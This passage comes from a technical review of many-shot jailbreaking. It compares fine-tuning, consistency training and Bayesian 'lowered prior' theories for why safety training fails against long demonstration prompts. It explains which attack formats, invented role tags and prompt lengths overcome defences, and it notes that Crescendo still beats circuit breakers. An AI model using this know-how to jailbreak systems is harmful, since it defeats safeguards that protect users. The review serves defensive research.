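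Kim and colleagues also suspect that training on harmful demonstrations addresses the wrong problem, because harmless ones worked at least as well in attacks on the Llama models. If they are right, the training data would have to include many kinds of long contexts.

### The small model whose curves flattened

Ackerman and Panickssery ran the most detailed open test of the idea. They fine-tuned all the layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for one pass over roughly 4,000 examples, beyond which more data had stopped helping in pilot runs. They built the many-shot prompts from a public set of harmful questions called Harmful1 and from the insults used by Anil and colleagues. The harmful prompts contained 8 to 49 demonstrations and the insulting ones 8 to 65. In each prompt, the researchers replaced the last answer with a refusal or a civil reply and computed the loss only on that replacement. To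 protect the model's other abilities, they added ordinary conversations and some number-sequence puzzles that it could solve only by learning from examples in the prompt.

Half of the many-shot prompts marked the speakers in their demonstrations with the model's real role tags, which are special tokens. The other half put the whole fictitious dialogue inside a single user message and marked each speaker with an invented tag, such as a bracketed word. An attacker would have to use the second format if the company hosting the model stripped real tags from users' input, a precaution called input sanitization.

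The tests used 0 to 48 demonstrations in steps of two, with 100 target questions per set. Two of the four sets, Harmful2 and Harmful3, came from sources not used in training. The researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the per-token NLL. The slopes appear to be changes per doubling of the number of demonstrations, since this interpretation reproduces the values the researchers report for the longest prompts. The intervals are the researchers' confidence intervals.

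| Test set | Original model, invented tags | Fine-tuned model, real tags | Fine-tuned model, invented tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | −0.022 ± 0.002 | −0.011 ± 0.002 | −0.013 ± 0.001 |
| Harmful2 | −0.003 ± 0.001 | +0.010 ± 0.001 | +0.003 ± 0.001 |
| Harmful3 | −0.007 ± 0.002 | +0.002 ± 0.001 | +0.001 ± 0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 ± 0.001 | +0.001 ± 0.001 | +0.005 ± 0.001 |

With real tags, the original model's slope on insults was also −0.013, and fine-tuning brought it to about zero. On the two unfamiliar sets, the fine-tuned model's slopes were slightly positive, so harmful answers became less likely as demonstrations accumulated. A power law with positive C and α cannot produce a rising curve. The model seems to have learned to become more cautious after a long run of bad answers, which is roughly what one would expect from its training data.

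Harmful1 is the exception. Its slope stayed clearly negative with either kind of tag, even though it was one of the two sources of training prompts.

The generated answers are clearer evidence. For the longest prompts (48 demonstrations, or 28 for Harmful3), the researchers had two other models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, judge whether each answer was appropriate. The table gives the percentage judged inappropriate, as a range where the judges differed.

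| Test set | Original, real tags | Original, invented tags | Fine-tuned, real tags | Fine-tuned, invented tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | 44–46 | 1 | 2 | 2–3 |
| Harmful2 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful3 | 21–22 | 0 | 4 | 0–1 |
| Insults | 96–97 | 54–73 | 0–3 | 1–2 |

At these lengths, fine-tuning nearly eliminated the attack. Stripping the role tags did at least as well on the three harmful sets without any extra training, but it left about half or more of the insults in place.

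The result for role tags conflicts with an earlier one from Anil and colleagues, who tested swapping the tags, translating them and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". On Claude 2.0 and the insults set, these changes shifted the curve but hardly affected its slope, and if anything they helped the attacker. The most likely reason for the difference is where the dialogue was placed. In the Llama experiments, real tags still surrounded the whole fictitious conversation and marked it as a user's text, which was evidence that the answers in it were not the model's own.

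A variant of the training that Ackerman and Panickssery discarded also suggests that who is speaking matters. They computed the loss on the fictitious assistant's harmful messages as well as on the final safe one, hoping that the model would learn to keep the two speakers apart. This was "remarkably effective" at flattening the slopes, but they dropped it because the model might also have been learning to behave badly. They also tried adding vectors representing the user or the assistant to the network's internal state. This either had no useful effect or disrupted normal use of the context too, and combining it with fine-tuning did not reliably beat fine-tuning alone.

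### Side effects on refusals and learning from examples

Ackerman and Panickssery tested whether the fine-tuned model resisted demonstrations simply by refusing more requests of every kind. They used 200 dangerous requests and 200 harmless ones that only look dangerous, all from the public benchmark OR-Bench. The fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests than the original model and at least as many of the dangerous ones.

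They also tested whether the fine-tuned model could still learn a new task from its prompt. Each example paired a string of sixteen ones and zeros with a string of the words "even" and "odd", and the model had to work out the rule from 1 to 64 examples without instructions. Fine-tuning did not change its performance.

A strict version of the shared-machinery explanation implies that developers cannot suppress harmful learning from demonstrations without damaging the harmless kind, but the parity test showed no such damage. However, the test covers only part of in-context learning. Its examples all sat inside one user message and taught an arbitrary rule, much like the number puzzles in the training data. The attack gets a model to copy the behavior of an assistant shown in the conversation. Users sometimes want this kind of copying too, for instance when they show a model several answers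 in a particular tone, and the parity test does not measure it.

There are signs that fine-tuning affected longer conversations. When the judges compared the two models' answers in long harmless dialogues, they tended to prefer the original model's, and the published examples suggest that the fine-tuned model had become terser. In conversations from the public site ChatBot Arena, the share of answers judged appropriate fell from 93% to 88% with one judge and from 78% to 69% with the other, though neither fall was statistically significant at this sample size. The researchers expect that a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would fix the problem.

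### Why the Claude and Llama results differ

The two supervised experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Claude | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training | About 1.07 billion tokens | About 4,000 examples, at most 33 million tokens |
| Demonstrations in training prompts | 1 to 10 | 8 to 49 (harmful), 8 to 65 (insults) |
| Demonstrations in tests | 1 to 30 | 0 to 48 |
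| Bad answers among the demonstrations | In half of the eight kinds of prompt | In every many-shot jailbreak prompt |
| Measure | NLL summed over the answer | NLL averaged per token |
| Fitted curve | Power law with a floor | Straight line on a log-log plot |
| Result | Exponent largely unchanged | Slopes flattened, some above zero |

Prompt length may explain why Claude did worse than Llama. The Llama tests stayed within the lengths used in training, whereas the Claude tests used prompts up to three times as long as those in training. If Claude had learned to resist only up to ten demonstrations, that would account for part of the disagreement. The amount of training cannot explain Claude's worse result, since Claude had at least thirty times as much as Llama.

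That would not explain all of the difference, because the Claude curve should then have been flat up to about ten demonstrations and fallen afterwards. Anil and colleagues describe no such bend, only one exponent that hardly changed over the whole range. The length of the training prompts may also have mattered in another way. Demonstrations have little effect on a well-trained model until there are a few dozen, so prompts with 30 or 50 would often have drawn a bad answer from the Llama model and given the training something to correct. Prompts with fewer than ten would seldom have done so. The results on insults fit this explanation less well, since about eight demonstrations were enough to make Claude 2.0 insult users more than half the time.

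The starting points also differed. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was a finished product that had probably already been through Meta's own many-shot training, so the extra examples may have strengthened an existing tendency. A small model may also be easier to make resistant, given that larger Claude 2.0 models learned faster from harmful demonstrations.

Part of the disagreement could come from how each team fitted its curves, since a straight line fitted on a log-log plot has a shallower slope when the floor K is higher, even if the exponent α is the same. For example, with α = 0.5, C = 1 and measurements at 1 and 48 demonstrations, the NLL falls from 2 to 1.14 if K is 1, which gives a slope of −0.14. If K is 9, the NLL falls from 10 to 9.14 and the slope is −0.02.

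So the flatter Llama curves do not prove that α fell. The difference hardly matters for safety, because Anil and colleagues count a higher floor, K, as an equally good solution. But they saw no significant change in K in their own runs, and a higher floor cannot explain why a curve rose on Harmful2. The two papers therefore seem to describe different effects of training rather than one effect plotted in different ways.

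These results partly support the missing-data explanation. Training on the right prompts can make a model resist demonstrations that previously overcame it, so standard safety data do lack something useful. But a billion tokens of many-shot training did not similarly improve Claude's exponent, so the absence of such prompts is not a sufficient explanation. Training versions of one model on prompts with up to 10, 50 and 250 demonstrations, and testing each version at every length, would do much to separate the effect of prompt length from other factors.

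### Flat curves beyond the trained length

Attackers can use longer prompts than the developers used in training. The Llama experiment offers only indirect evidence about whether the training would work against such prompts, since none of its tests had more than 48 demonstrations. Success on Harmful2 and Harmful3 shows that the training carried over to new questions, but not whether it would carry over to longer prompts.

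For Harmful1, the researchers' projection that the jailbreak would start to work on the fine-tuned model at around 256 demonstrations is rough. The logarithm of the NLL was 0.03 after 48 demonstrations and falls by 0.011 with each doubling, so it would reach zero, where the NLL is 1.0, after about 2.7 more doublings, or roughly 320 demonstrations. Starting instead from the fitted intercept of 0.10 gives about 550.

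The threshold of 1.0 is also uncertain because it comes from a single set of questions. With invented tags, the original model produced insults more than half the time even though its NLL on that task was well above 1.0, so the threshold clearly varies with the task. Fine-tuning may also have changed it.

Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that a flattened curve might begin to fall at lengths they could not test, but they point out that Anil and colleagues saw no change of slope even with hundreds of demonstrations. Those curves came from models without targeted training, however, so they provide little evidence about what happens when prompts exceed the lengths a model was trained on. Ackerman and Panickssery also reply that developers can train on longer prompts if the curve does start to fall. That could become expensive with context windows of a million tokens.

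A direct check should be possible. The 256 demonstrations would need about 32,000 tokens. Ackerman and Panickssery give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, but Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models on up to 128,000.

*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical analysis of how far training on short attacks protects against long ones. It covers adversarial suffixes, which are strings of tokens that a search algorithm finds and the attacker appends to a harmful request. Longer suffixes make stronger attacks but take much more computation to find. Fu and colleagues conclude that defending against suffixes of length M requires training only on suffixes of length proportional to √M.

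Their proof concerns a much simpler system, a one-layer network with linear attention that learns a linear rule from examples in its prompt. An attacker appends M extra examples and may shift each input by a limited amount in order to make the network's prediction as wrong as possible. The network trains against such attacks with M_train corrupted examples and then faces M_test of them. The bound on its error grows with the ratio

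√M_test / M_train

Fu and colleagues then trained five open language models against real suffixes. In every experiment, training with 20-token suffixes cut the success rate of suffixes up to 120 tokens long by at least 30%.

This looks encouraging for defense against many-shot jailbreaking, but the comparison with Claude suggests caution. Training on 20 tokens and testing on 120 gives a ratio of about 0.55. Anil and colleagues went from 10 demonstrations to 30, which gives almost exactly the same ratio, and their exponent did not change. The two results are compatible because Fu and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded, not how quickly they strengthened with length. Claude's higher intercept is also a form of protection. For any fixed M_train, the bound keeps growing with M_test, so even in the simplified system the guarantee weakens as the attack gets longer, though more slowly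 than the attack grows.

The proof also covers a different kind of attack, in which the extra examples still follow the correct rule and the attacker only disturbs their inputs. A many-shot prompt consists of clean, consistent examples of a different rule, and a network that is good at learning from context ought to pick it up. A network that resists disturbed inputs will therefore not necessarily resist many-shot prompts.

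### Training for consistent behaviour

Training on refusals teaches a model what to say after a harmful context, while a more recent group of methods, called consistency training, teaches it to respond to an altered prompt as it would to the plain version. This is close to what a flat curve requires, which is that the model behaves the same after n demonstrations as after none.

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, compared two forms of it. The first trains the model to give the altered prompt the same answer that it originally gave to the plain one. The second works on activations, the vectors of numbers inside the network that represent the text at each layer and position. It minimises

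Σ ‖h(altered)[ℓ, t] − h₀(plain)[ℓ, t]‖²

where h₀ is the activation in a frozen copy of the original model, h is the activation in the model under training, ℓ runs over the layers and t over the last few tokens that the two prompts have in common. In the jailbreak experiments there are only about six such tokens, the ones that close the user's turn and open the assistant's.

The team trained five reasoning models on about 100 pairs each, with each pair containing a plain harmful request and a disguised version of it. They then trained a separate attacker model against each defended model. The attackers succeeded almost every time against the undefended models. Activation training reduced their success to nearly zero on three of the five models, while training the models to match answers was much less reliable. Activation training lowered scores on a general knowledge test by a few points.

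Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning resembles the weaker of the two forms, because it too supervises only the final answer. They also tested it on fixed prompts, with no attacker adapting to the defence, so their low attack success rates may overstate how well it would hold up in use.

The objective could be applied to many-shot prompts as well as disguised requests, with a bare harmful request as the plain prompt and the same request after n demonstrations as the altered one. If training made the two sets of activations identical for every n, the probability of the first word of the answer would no longer depend on n. Later words could still change, because the network can attend to the demonstrations when generating those words. Developers would have to limit the training to harmful requests, or the model would also stop learning from useful examples.

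*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model writes its own answer to the altered prompt, and a frozen copy that sees only the plain request scores each token. Training then reduces the gap between the two models' probabilities. Against an adaptive attacker, this defence succeeded on close to 99% of harmful requests that were not used in training. Fine-tuning on fixed answers reduced general ability, in one case lowering a mathematics score by 28 points, and the new method largely avoided these losses. Anthropic's reinforcement learning also trained the model on its own answers but left the exponent unchanged, so doing that is not enough. The new method adds a target for every token, taken from the model's behaviour without the altered context.

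Both teams trained and tested their jailbreak defences on reworded single requests, so it is not yet known how such methods affect the exponent. Results for circuit breakers, another defence that acts on activations, give some reason to doubt that they would help. Circuit breakers train a network to divert its internal state whenever it starts to represent harmful content. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that they are still highly vulnerable to Crescendo, an attack that approaches a harmful request gradually over several turns. Crescendo uses a few turns rather than a long list of demonstrations, but it also relies on earlier parts of the conversation to change how the model responds to the last one.

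## The theory that safety training lowers a prior

In Anthropic's experiments, both standard and targeted training made harmful answers less likely at the outset but left the exponent almost unchanged. One theory that could explain both results uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence. It treats a language model as holding several personas, or tasks, any of which might be producing the text, such as a careful assistant or an assistant that complies with anything. The prior is the weight the model gives a persona before any demonstrations, and the posterior is the weight after them. According to the theory, safety training lowers the prior of the harmful persona but does not change how strongly each demonstration counts as evidence for that persona.

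With two personas, Bayes' rule takes a simple form:

posterior odds = prior odds × rⁿ

The odds are the weight of the harmful persona divided by the weight of the safe one, and n is the number of demonstrations. The likelihood ratio r is how many times more probable a demonstration is under the harmful persona than under the safe one.

Suppose the prior odds of the harmful persona are one in a million and r is 2. The odds become even after about 20 demonstrations, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. If more training cuts the prior odds by another factor of a million, to one in a trillion, the attacker needs about 40 demonstrations, only twice as many.

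Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + n · log r

Safety training changes the first term, and demonstrations change the second. If training lowers the prior by some factor, an attacker's demonstrations have to offset only the logarithm of that factor.

Ordinary training would plausibly affect mainly the prior, because lowering the prior is enough for a model to handle the bare requests and short dialogues in most safety data. The theory is therefore compatible with the missing-data explanation, and it adds that the model fails to learn to give less weight to a long run of compliance.

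### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

A general result of this kind appeared before anyone had named many-shot jailbreaking. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, consider any behaviour that one can score sentence by sentence, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. A model's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of the sentence it writes next. They assume that the model's probabilities for whole texts are a mixture:

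P = ρ · P₋ + (1 − ρ) · P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and ρ is the prior weight of the bad one. (Wolf and colleagues write α for this weight and β for the quantity called d below. The letters differ here because α already stands for the exponent.) The theorem needs three conditions:

- The weight ρ is greater than zero.
- The bad component behaves badly after every prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number g.
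- The two components are distinguishable. In text sampled from P₋, each new sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, and the average logarithm of that ratio stays above a positive number d however long the text becomes.

Under these conditions, for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below g + ε, and its length in sentences is

(1/d) · (log 1/ρ + log 1/ε + log 4)

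Here d corresponds to log r in the example, and the prompt length again depends on the prior only through its logarithm. This length is an upper bound, so shorter prompts may work too.

The proof begins by sampling k sentences from the bad component to form a prompt s. The log of P₋(s)/P₊(s) is a sum of k terms, one per sentence, each with an expected value above d, so the expected sum is above kd. Some prompt must have a log ratio at least as large as this average, and for that prompt P₊(s)/P₋(s) is below e^(−kd).

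Bayes' rule then gives the weight of the bad component after that prompt:

weight of P₋ after s = 1 / (1 + ((1 − ρ)/ρ) · P₊(s)/P₋(s))

As the ratio P₊(s)/P₋(s) shrinks, this weight approaches 1 and the model behaves increasingly like P₋. Wolf and colleagues show that the average scores of the model and P₋ differ by at most 2 · ((1 − ρ)/ρ) · P₊(s)/P₋(s). The difference is below ε when the ratio is below ρε/4, and solving e^(−kd) = ρε/4 for k gives the length in the theorem.

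This argument shows only that a suitable prompt exists. By also assuming a limit on how much the log ratio varies, Wolf and colleagues show that most prompts sampled from the bad component work if they are at least about twice as long.

### What the assumptions exclude

The mixture assumption is weak, because anyone can split a probability distribution into two parts and call one of them worse. The stronger assumptions are that the bad part stays bad and stays distinguishable. For example, the theorem does not apply to a model that gives a harmful answer one time in a million at every turn, regardless of what came before. Its harmful answers have a nonzero probability, but no prompt can make them more likely. The probability of twenty harmful answers in a row is 10⁻¹²⁰, so a component that produces them every time can have at most that weight.

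The theorem covers only behaviours that belong to a persistent and recognisable component of the model, a condition that short summaries tend to omit. In their abstract, Wolf and colleagues refer to any behaviour with a finite probability, within the limits of their framework, and Anil and colleagues describe the result as covering any behaviour the model is capable of.

If training removed that component entirely, ρ would be zero, log 1/ρ would be infinite and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since no amount of evidence can raise a prior of zero. But removal would be hard to distinguish from a very small prior. From rough experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues suggest values of log 1/ρ between 18 and 30, which correspond to priors from about one in 66 million to one in ten trillion. A developer who sampled a hundred thousand answers to bare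 requests would most likely see no sign of a component that rare.

A prior of zero would also protect only a model that selects among personas it already has. Language models can learn some new patterns from the prompt, such as swapped labels for positive and negative sentences. A model with that ability might reconstruct the harmful behaviour from the demonstrations.

The other solution is to reduce d to zero. If a long run of harmful answers is equally likely to precede a reply from a safe assistant or a harmful one, the model can't use the run to infer which assistant it is. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning may have worked partly this way, since it trained the model on many dialogues in which a refusal followed harmful answers.

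Wolf and colleagues also prove a version of this result for conversations in which the model writes its own replies. A safe reply is evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to supply extra text to outweigh it. Many-shot jailbreaking avoids the need for this extra text because the attacker also writes the assistant's replies.

The theorem does not imply that safety training changes only the prior. Wolf and colleagues estimated that d is about five times smaller in a base model than in the version trained with RLHF, and they conjecture that RLHF lowers ρ while raising d. If so, training would make the harmful persona rarer but each piece of evidence for it stronger. The estimate is only suggestive, because they used separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins for the components, which nobody can extract from a real model.

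### Deriving the Bayesian scaling law

Arora and colleagues derive a curve for how the probability of a harmful answer changes with each demonstration, which a bound on the length of one prompt does not provide. They assume that the demonstrations are independent once the task is known, and that all are equally informative, as if the prompt repeated one example.

Let H be the harmful task and S the safe one, with priors ρ_H and ρ_S. Let p_H and p_S be the probabilities that each task gives to the kind of answer in the demonstrations. The probability of n such answers is p_Hⁿ under H and p_Sⁿ under S, so Bayes' rule gives

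P(H | n) = ρ_H · p_Hⁿ / (ρ_H · p_Hⁿ + ρ_S · p_Sⁿ)

The model's prediction for the next answer is the average of the two tasks' predictions, weighted by their posteriors:

P(next answer harmful | n) = p_H · P(H | n) + p_S · P(S | n)

Substituting the posteriors gives the law for two tasks:

P(next answer harmful | n) = (ρ_H · p_Hⁿ⁺¹ + ρ_S · p_Sⁿ⁺¹) / (ρ_H · p_Hⁿ + ρ_S · p_Sⁿ)

With no demonstrations, this equals ρ_H · p_H + ρ_S · p_S. As n grows, it approaches p_H, whatever the prior was. The curve therefore levels off at both ends, whereas a power law levels off only at large n. Arora and colleagues count this difference in their law's favour. In terms of this law, the theory is that safety training lowers the prior ρ_H and leaves everything else unchanged.

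Arora and colleagues then add a coefficient that multiplies n in the exponents. They call it the in-context learning efficiency and write it as K. Here it is k, to keep it apart from the floor of the power law. They introduce it because a demonstration usually contains many tokens and some demonstrations are more informative than others. Its effect is to make the likelihood ratio for one demonstration

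r = (p_H / p_S)ᵏ

The coefficient k matters more than this justification suggests, because without it p_S determines both how improbable a harmful answer is under the safe persona and how strong the evidence from one demonstration is. Suppose p_H is 0.5 and p_S is a million times smaller. If k is 1, a single demonstration multiplies the odds by a million, which is enough to cancel a prior of one in a million. With k at 0.05, each demonstration multiplies the odds by only about 2, and the attacker again needs 20 to cancel the same prior.

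A small k thus describes a model that learns from demonstrations much more slowly than its own probabilities would justify. The law does not explain why k has its value, or why safety training should leave it unchanged. It is equally compatible with training that changes k, p_H or p_S, so only measurements can show which of them changed. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners, because other formulas fitted their data about as well.

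### Evidence that weakens as it accumulates

In the simple version of the theory, the hundredth demonstration adds as much evidence as the first. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, instead assume that later demonstrations add less evidence than earlier ones. They compare one persona with its opposite, using questions that a model answers "yes" or "no".

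They take the discount from the power law. If the NLL of the m-th demonstration lies A · m^(−α) above its floor, the total over the first n demonstrations is approximately

A · (1^(−α) + 2^(−α) + … + n^(−α)) ≈ (A / (1 − α)) · n^(1−α)

The approximation replaces the sum by an integral and requires α to be less than 1. Bigelow and colleagues use this total as the evidence for the persona, in place of one that grows in proportion to n. Writing γ for A/(1 − α) and b for the log prior odds, they get

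log posterior odds = b + γ · n^(1−α)

P(answer matches the persona) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − γ · n^(1−α)))

An intermediate equation in the paper has the signs reversed, but its final formula agrees with this one. That formula also has a term for activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Steering has the same effect as changing b.

The persona becomes the more likely of the two when the log odds reach zero:

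n* = (−b / γ)^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0, this reduces to the original example. With α = 0.5, γ = log 2 and prior odds of one in a million, the square root of n has to reach about 20, so the attacker needs about 400 demonstrations. With prior odds of one in a trillion, the square root has to reach about 40, so the attacker needs about 1,600.

| Prior odds | No discount (α = 0) | Discounted (α = 0.5) |
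|---|---|---|
| One in a million | about 20 | about 400 |
| One in a trillion | about 40 | about 1,600 |

Lowering the prior helps the developer more when there is discounting. The second millionfold cut now raises the number of demonstrations the attack needs from 400 to 1,600, whereas without discounting it added only 20. With α = 0.75, the attack would need about 160,000 demonstrations after the first cut and 2.5 million after the second, and neither number would fit even in a context window of a million tokens. So even if training changes only the prior, the attack could become impractical.

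The formula cannot explain why NLL follows a power law, because Bigelow and colleagues assume the power law. The NLL it predicts also does not follow that same power law. Before the transition, the NLL of the matching answer is close to −b − γ · n^(1−α), and well after it the NLL shrinks roughly as exp(−b − γ · n^(1−α)). Neither expression has the form C · n^(−α) + K. Bigelow and colleagues also say that their model fits averages of a language model's behaviour better than it fits the raw data, so it may describe a population of prompts better than any single prompt.

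### How well the theory matches the measured curves

The curves that Anil and colleagues measured during training, in which C rose while α and K hardly changed, provide a test. Suppose the safe persona almost never gives the harmful answer. Until the harmful persona becomes likely, the NLL of that answer is then roughly

NLL(n) ≈ log(1 / prior odds) − evidence from n demonstrations + NLL of the wording

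The last term measures how improbable the exact words are once the model has adopted the harmful persona. Lowering the prior by a factor of a million adds log 1,000,000, or 13.8, to the NLL at every n before the transition. In a fitted power law, an added constant raises the floor K, not C.

The table below uses the discounted example with α = 0.5 and leaves out the cost of the wording.

| Demonstrations | NLL, prior odds one in a million | NLL, prior odds one in a trillion | Ratio |
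|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.1 | 26.9 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 11.0 | 24.9 | 2.3 |
| 64 | 8.3 | 22.1 | 2.7 |
| 256 | 2.8 | 16.5 | 5.9 |

The two curves would be parallel on ordinary axes until the first one nears its transition, but not on log-log axes, where parallel curves have a constant ratio, because the ratio here keeps growing. Straight lines drawn on log-log axes between 1 and 64 demonstrations would have slopes of about −0.11 and −0.05. A researcher who fitted such lines would conclude that training had halved the exponent, even though each demonstration provides the same amount of evidence as before.

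The published plots are not precise enough to rule out an added constant by eye, because the NLL of a whole answer is so large. If a curve on the deception plot fell from 540 to 510, adding 30 would make it fall from 570 to 540, while a parallel shift that also started at 570 would end at 538. The difference could be larger on the insults plot for reinforcement learning. If a curve there fell from 120 to 100, adding 40 would make it fall from 160 to 140, while a parallel shift that also started at 160 would end at 133. The report that K did not change significantly is fairly weak evidence against an added constant, because short prompts determine K poorly.

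The insult results also raise a problem that does not depend on the fit. About eight demonstrations were enough to make Claude 2.0 insult users more than half the time. Once the posterior of the insulting persona exceeds one half, a low prior can add no more than log 2, or 0.69, to the NLL. Checkpoints that differ only in their priors should therefore have almost the same NLL at 32 demonstrations. But if C rises and α stays at, say, 0.5, a gap in NLL of 40 at one demonstration is still about 7 at 32. Most of that 7 would have to come from something other than the prior, such as a change in the model's writing style, unless a minority of questions were still far from their transition.

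The shapes of the curves also don't match. Under the discounted formula, the NLL before the transition drops by more with each doubling of n. When α is 0.5, each drop is about 1.4 times the one before. Under a power law the drops shrink, and for the same α each is about 0.7 times the one before. The averaged curves that Anil and colleagues fitted with power laws do not appear to show the growing drops that the discounted formula predicts.

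If safety training only lowers the prior, each demonstration is still as strong a piece of evidence as before. The theory therefore explains why demonstrations keep working after safety training, and why a very large reduction in harmful answers to requests without demonstrations may delay an attack only moderately. In a power law fitted to NLL, the simplest version of the theory predicts a change in K, or a shallower slope if the fit has no floor, so demonstrations keeping their full strength does not guarantee an unchanged exponent.

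### What averaging over requests might add

The measured NLL is an average over many requests, and an average can have a different shape from the individual curves. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes this for attacks that try many variations of one request. If each attempt at a request has the same chance of success, the probability that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially with k. The average of that probability over a mix of easy and very hard requests can shrink much more slowly. In the paper, minus the logarithm of the average success rate followed a power law in k for several leading models on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Llama 3 8B Instruct was an exception. Whether averaging produces a power law depends on how many very hard requests there are.

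A similar argument could apply to demonstrations. Suppose that request i needs nᵢ demonstrations, and that its NLL falls linearly until n = nᵢ, then stays at the level due to wording alone. The average NLL above that level depends only on the requests that need more than n demonstrations. If the share of such requests falls as n^(−(1+α)), the average NLL above that level falls as n^(−α), which is a power law even though no single request follows one.

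The effect of training on this average depends on how training changes the priors. Cutting every prior by the same factor adds the same number of demonstrations to each nᵢ. This moves the whole curve right by that number, which is not a parallel shift on log-log axes. If training instead doubles every log prior, odds of one in a thousand become one in a million, and odds of one in a million become one in a trillion. Every nᵢ then doubles, C grows by a factor of 2^(1+α), and α and K stay the same, which is the pattern Anil and colleagues report.

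So a version of the prior explanation can reproduce an unchanged exponent, but it needs two further assumptions that don't follow from Bayes' rule, one about how difficulty varies among requests and one about which requests training affects most. Plotting a separate curve for each request would help to test these assumptions, because this version predicts straight-line falls and sharp bends that disappear when the curves are averaged.

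Anil and colleagues derive a power law differently, without using priors. In their simplified network, one attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier in the text, takes an equal average of one vector from each demonstration. The later layers receive information about the demonstrations only through this average. As the number of demonstrations, n, grows, the average approaches a fixed vector and its variance shrinks as 1/n. The gap between the expected probability of a successful attack and its limit then also shrinks as 1/n, which is a power law with an exponent of 1.

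In this model the exponent comes from the averaging, so training that altered only the later layers could change C and K but not the exponent. This explains the main finding more directly than a lower prior does. However, the model always gives an exponent of 1, whereas Anil and colleagues found larger exponents in larger models of the Claude 2.0 family. They left testing this mechanism to future work. Arora and colleagues doubt that it is the real mechanism, because curves that level off at both ends fit language models better than a plain power law does.

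## Tests of the prior explanation in small and open models

Researchers can test the prior explanation by fitting the Bayesian law to a model before and after safety training. They can then check whether training changed only the prior, or also the efficiency k and the probability of each task's examples under that task.

Arora and colleagues ran this test on small networks that they trained from scratch, and then on Llama 3.1 8B. Bigelow and colleagues instead shifted the prior without training, by changing the activations of existing models, and checked whether demonstrations still had as much effect.

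### Networks trained on artificial text

Nobody knows the true priors behind real text, so Arora and colleagues began with artificial text, using a design from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). The text comes from hidden Markov models, which are simple generators that are always in one of several states. At each step, the generator emits a token, with fixed probabilities that depend on its state, and then moves to another state, also with fixed probabilities. A reader sees the tokens but not the states.

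Each document comes from a single generator, so a network predicts the text better if it can infer the generator from the early tokens. The generators represent personas, and a prompt of examples from one generator represents a many-shot prompt.

Arora and colleagues trained seven networks with the GPT-2 architecture on data drawn equally from five generators. The networks had 1 to 16 layers and 8 to 114 million parameters. Each received about the same amount of computation, so the smaller ones made more passes over the data. Each test prompt was a series of short token sequences from one generator, and the researchers recorded the probability of the correct last token in each sequence. Only networks with at least three layers learned from the examples in the prompt.

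The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, which matches how the team made the data. The efficiency k rose with the length of the examples, as it should if longer examples carry more information. The parameters therefore seem to measure what their names suggest, at least here. But this setting favours the theory because the text comes from a random choice among five generators. This makes the best possible predictor Bayesian, which is not guaranteed for real text.

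### Fine-tuning at different doses

To imitate safety training, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned each network on text from one favoured generator. They varied the amount of this text from 1% to 100% of the amount in five passes over the pretraining data. They then tested whether examples from the other four generators could bring the suppressed behaviour back. They cite a 2024 paper by Xhonneux and others as earlier evidence that demonstrations can revive behaviour suppressed by fine-tuning, and they set out to learn what fine-tuning had changed.

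A small amount of training strongly changed the prior but left the networks' knowledge of each generator largely intact. Knowledge here means the probability that the fitted law gives to a generator's own tokens once the network has identified that generator. As training continued, the prior shifted abruptly to the favoured generator, and larger networks needed more training to reach this shift. Heavier training also reduced knowledge of the four disfavoured generators, so examples could no longer fully restore the old behaviour.

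Safety training may therefore be ineffective partly because developers do too little of it. Arora and colleagues suggest that developers spend too little computation on instruction tuning, compared with pretraining, to change more than the prior. The largest amount of fine-tuning in their own experiments was a much larger share of pretraining. It equaled all of the 16-layer network's pretraining, which was only five passes over the data, and about 19% of the three-layer network's, which was 27 passes.

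A developer could not simply copy the heavy dose of training, because a commercial model has to lose a few harmful behaviours and keep thousands of useful ones. The experiment suppressed every generator except one, so it cannot show whether such selective forgetting is possible.

The effect of network size is harder to interpret because the main text and the plot's caption disagree. According to the main text, knowledge of the generators changed after about the same number of examples in every network, while the prior changed much more slowly in the larger ones. According to the caption, knowledge was suppressed more slowly in larger networks. If the main text is right, larger networks lose relatively more knowledge by the time their priors shift, which would weaken the case that training changes only the prior of a model with billions of parameters.

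The effect of model size also depended on how the team had pretrained the models. In a separate run, the team trained every model for the same number of passes over the data, which left the small ones undertrained. Fine-tuning then appeared to be much more superficial in large models than in small ones, but this difference mostly disappeared when the team trained every model with the same amount of computation.

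### Preference training on the same networks

Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment with DPO, as a stand-in for RLHF. Each training example paired a preferred text y₊ from the favoured generator with a rejected text y₋ from one of the others. DPO adjusts the network to increase

log σ( β · log[π(y₊) / π_ref(y₊)] − β · log[π(y₋) / π_ref(y₋)] )

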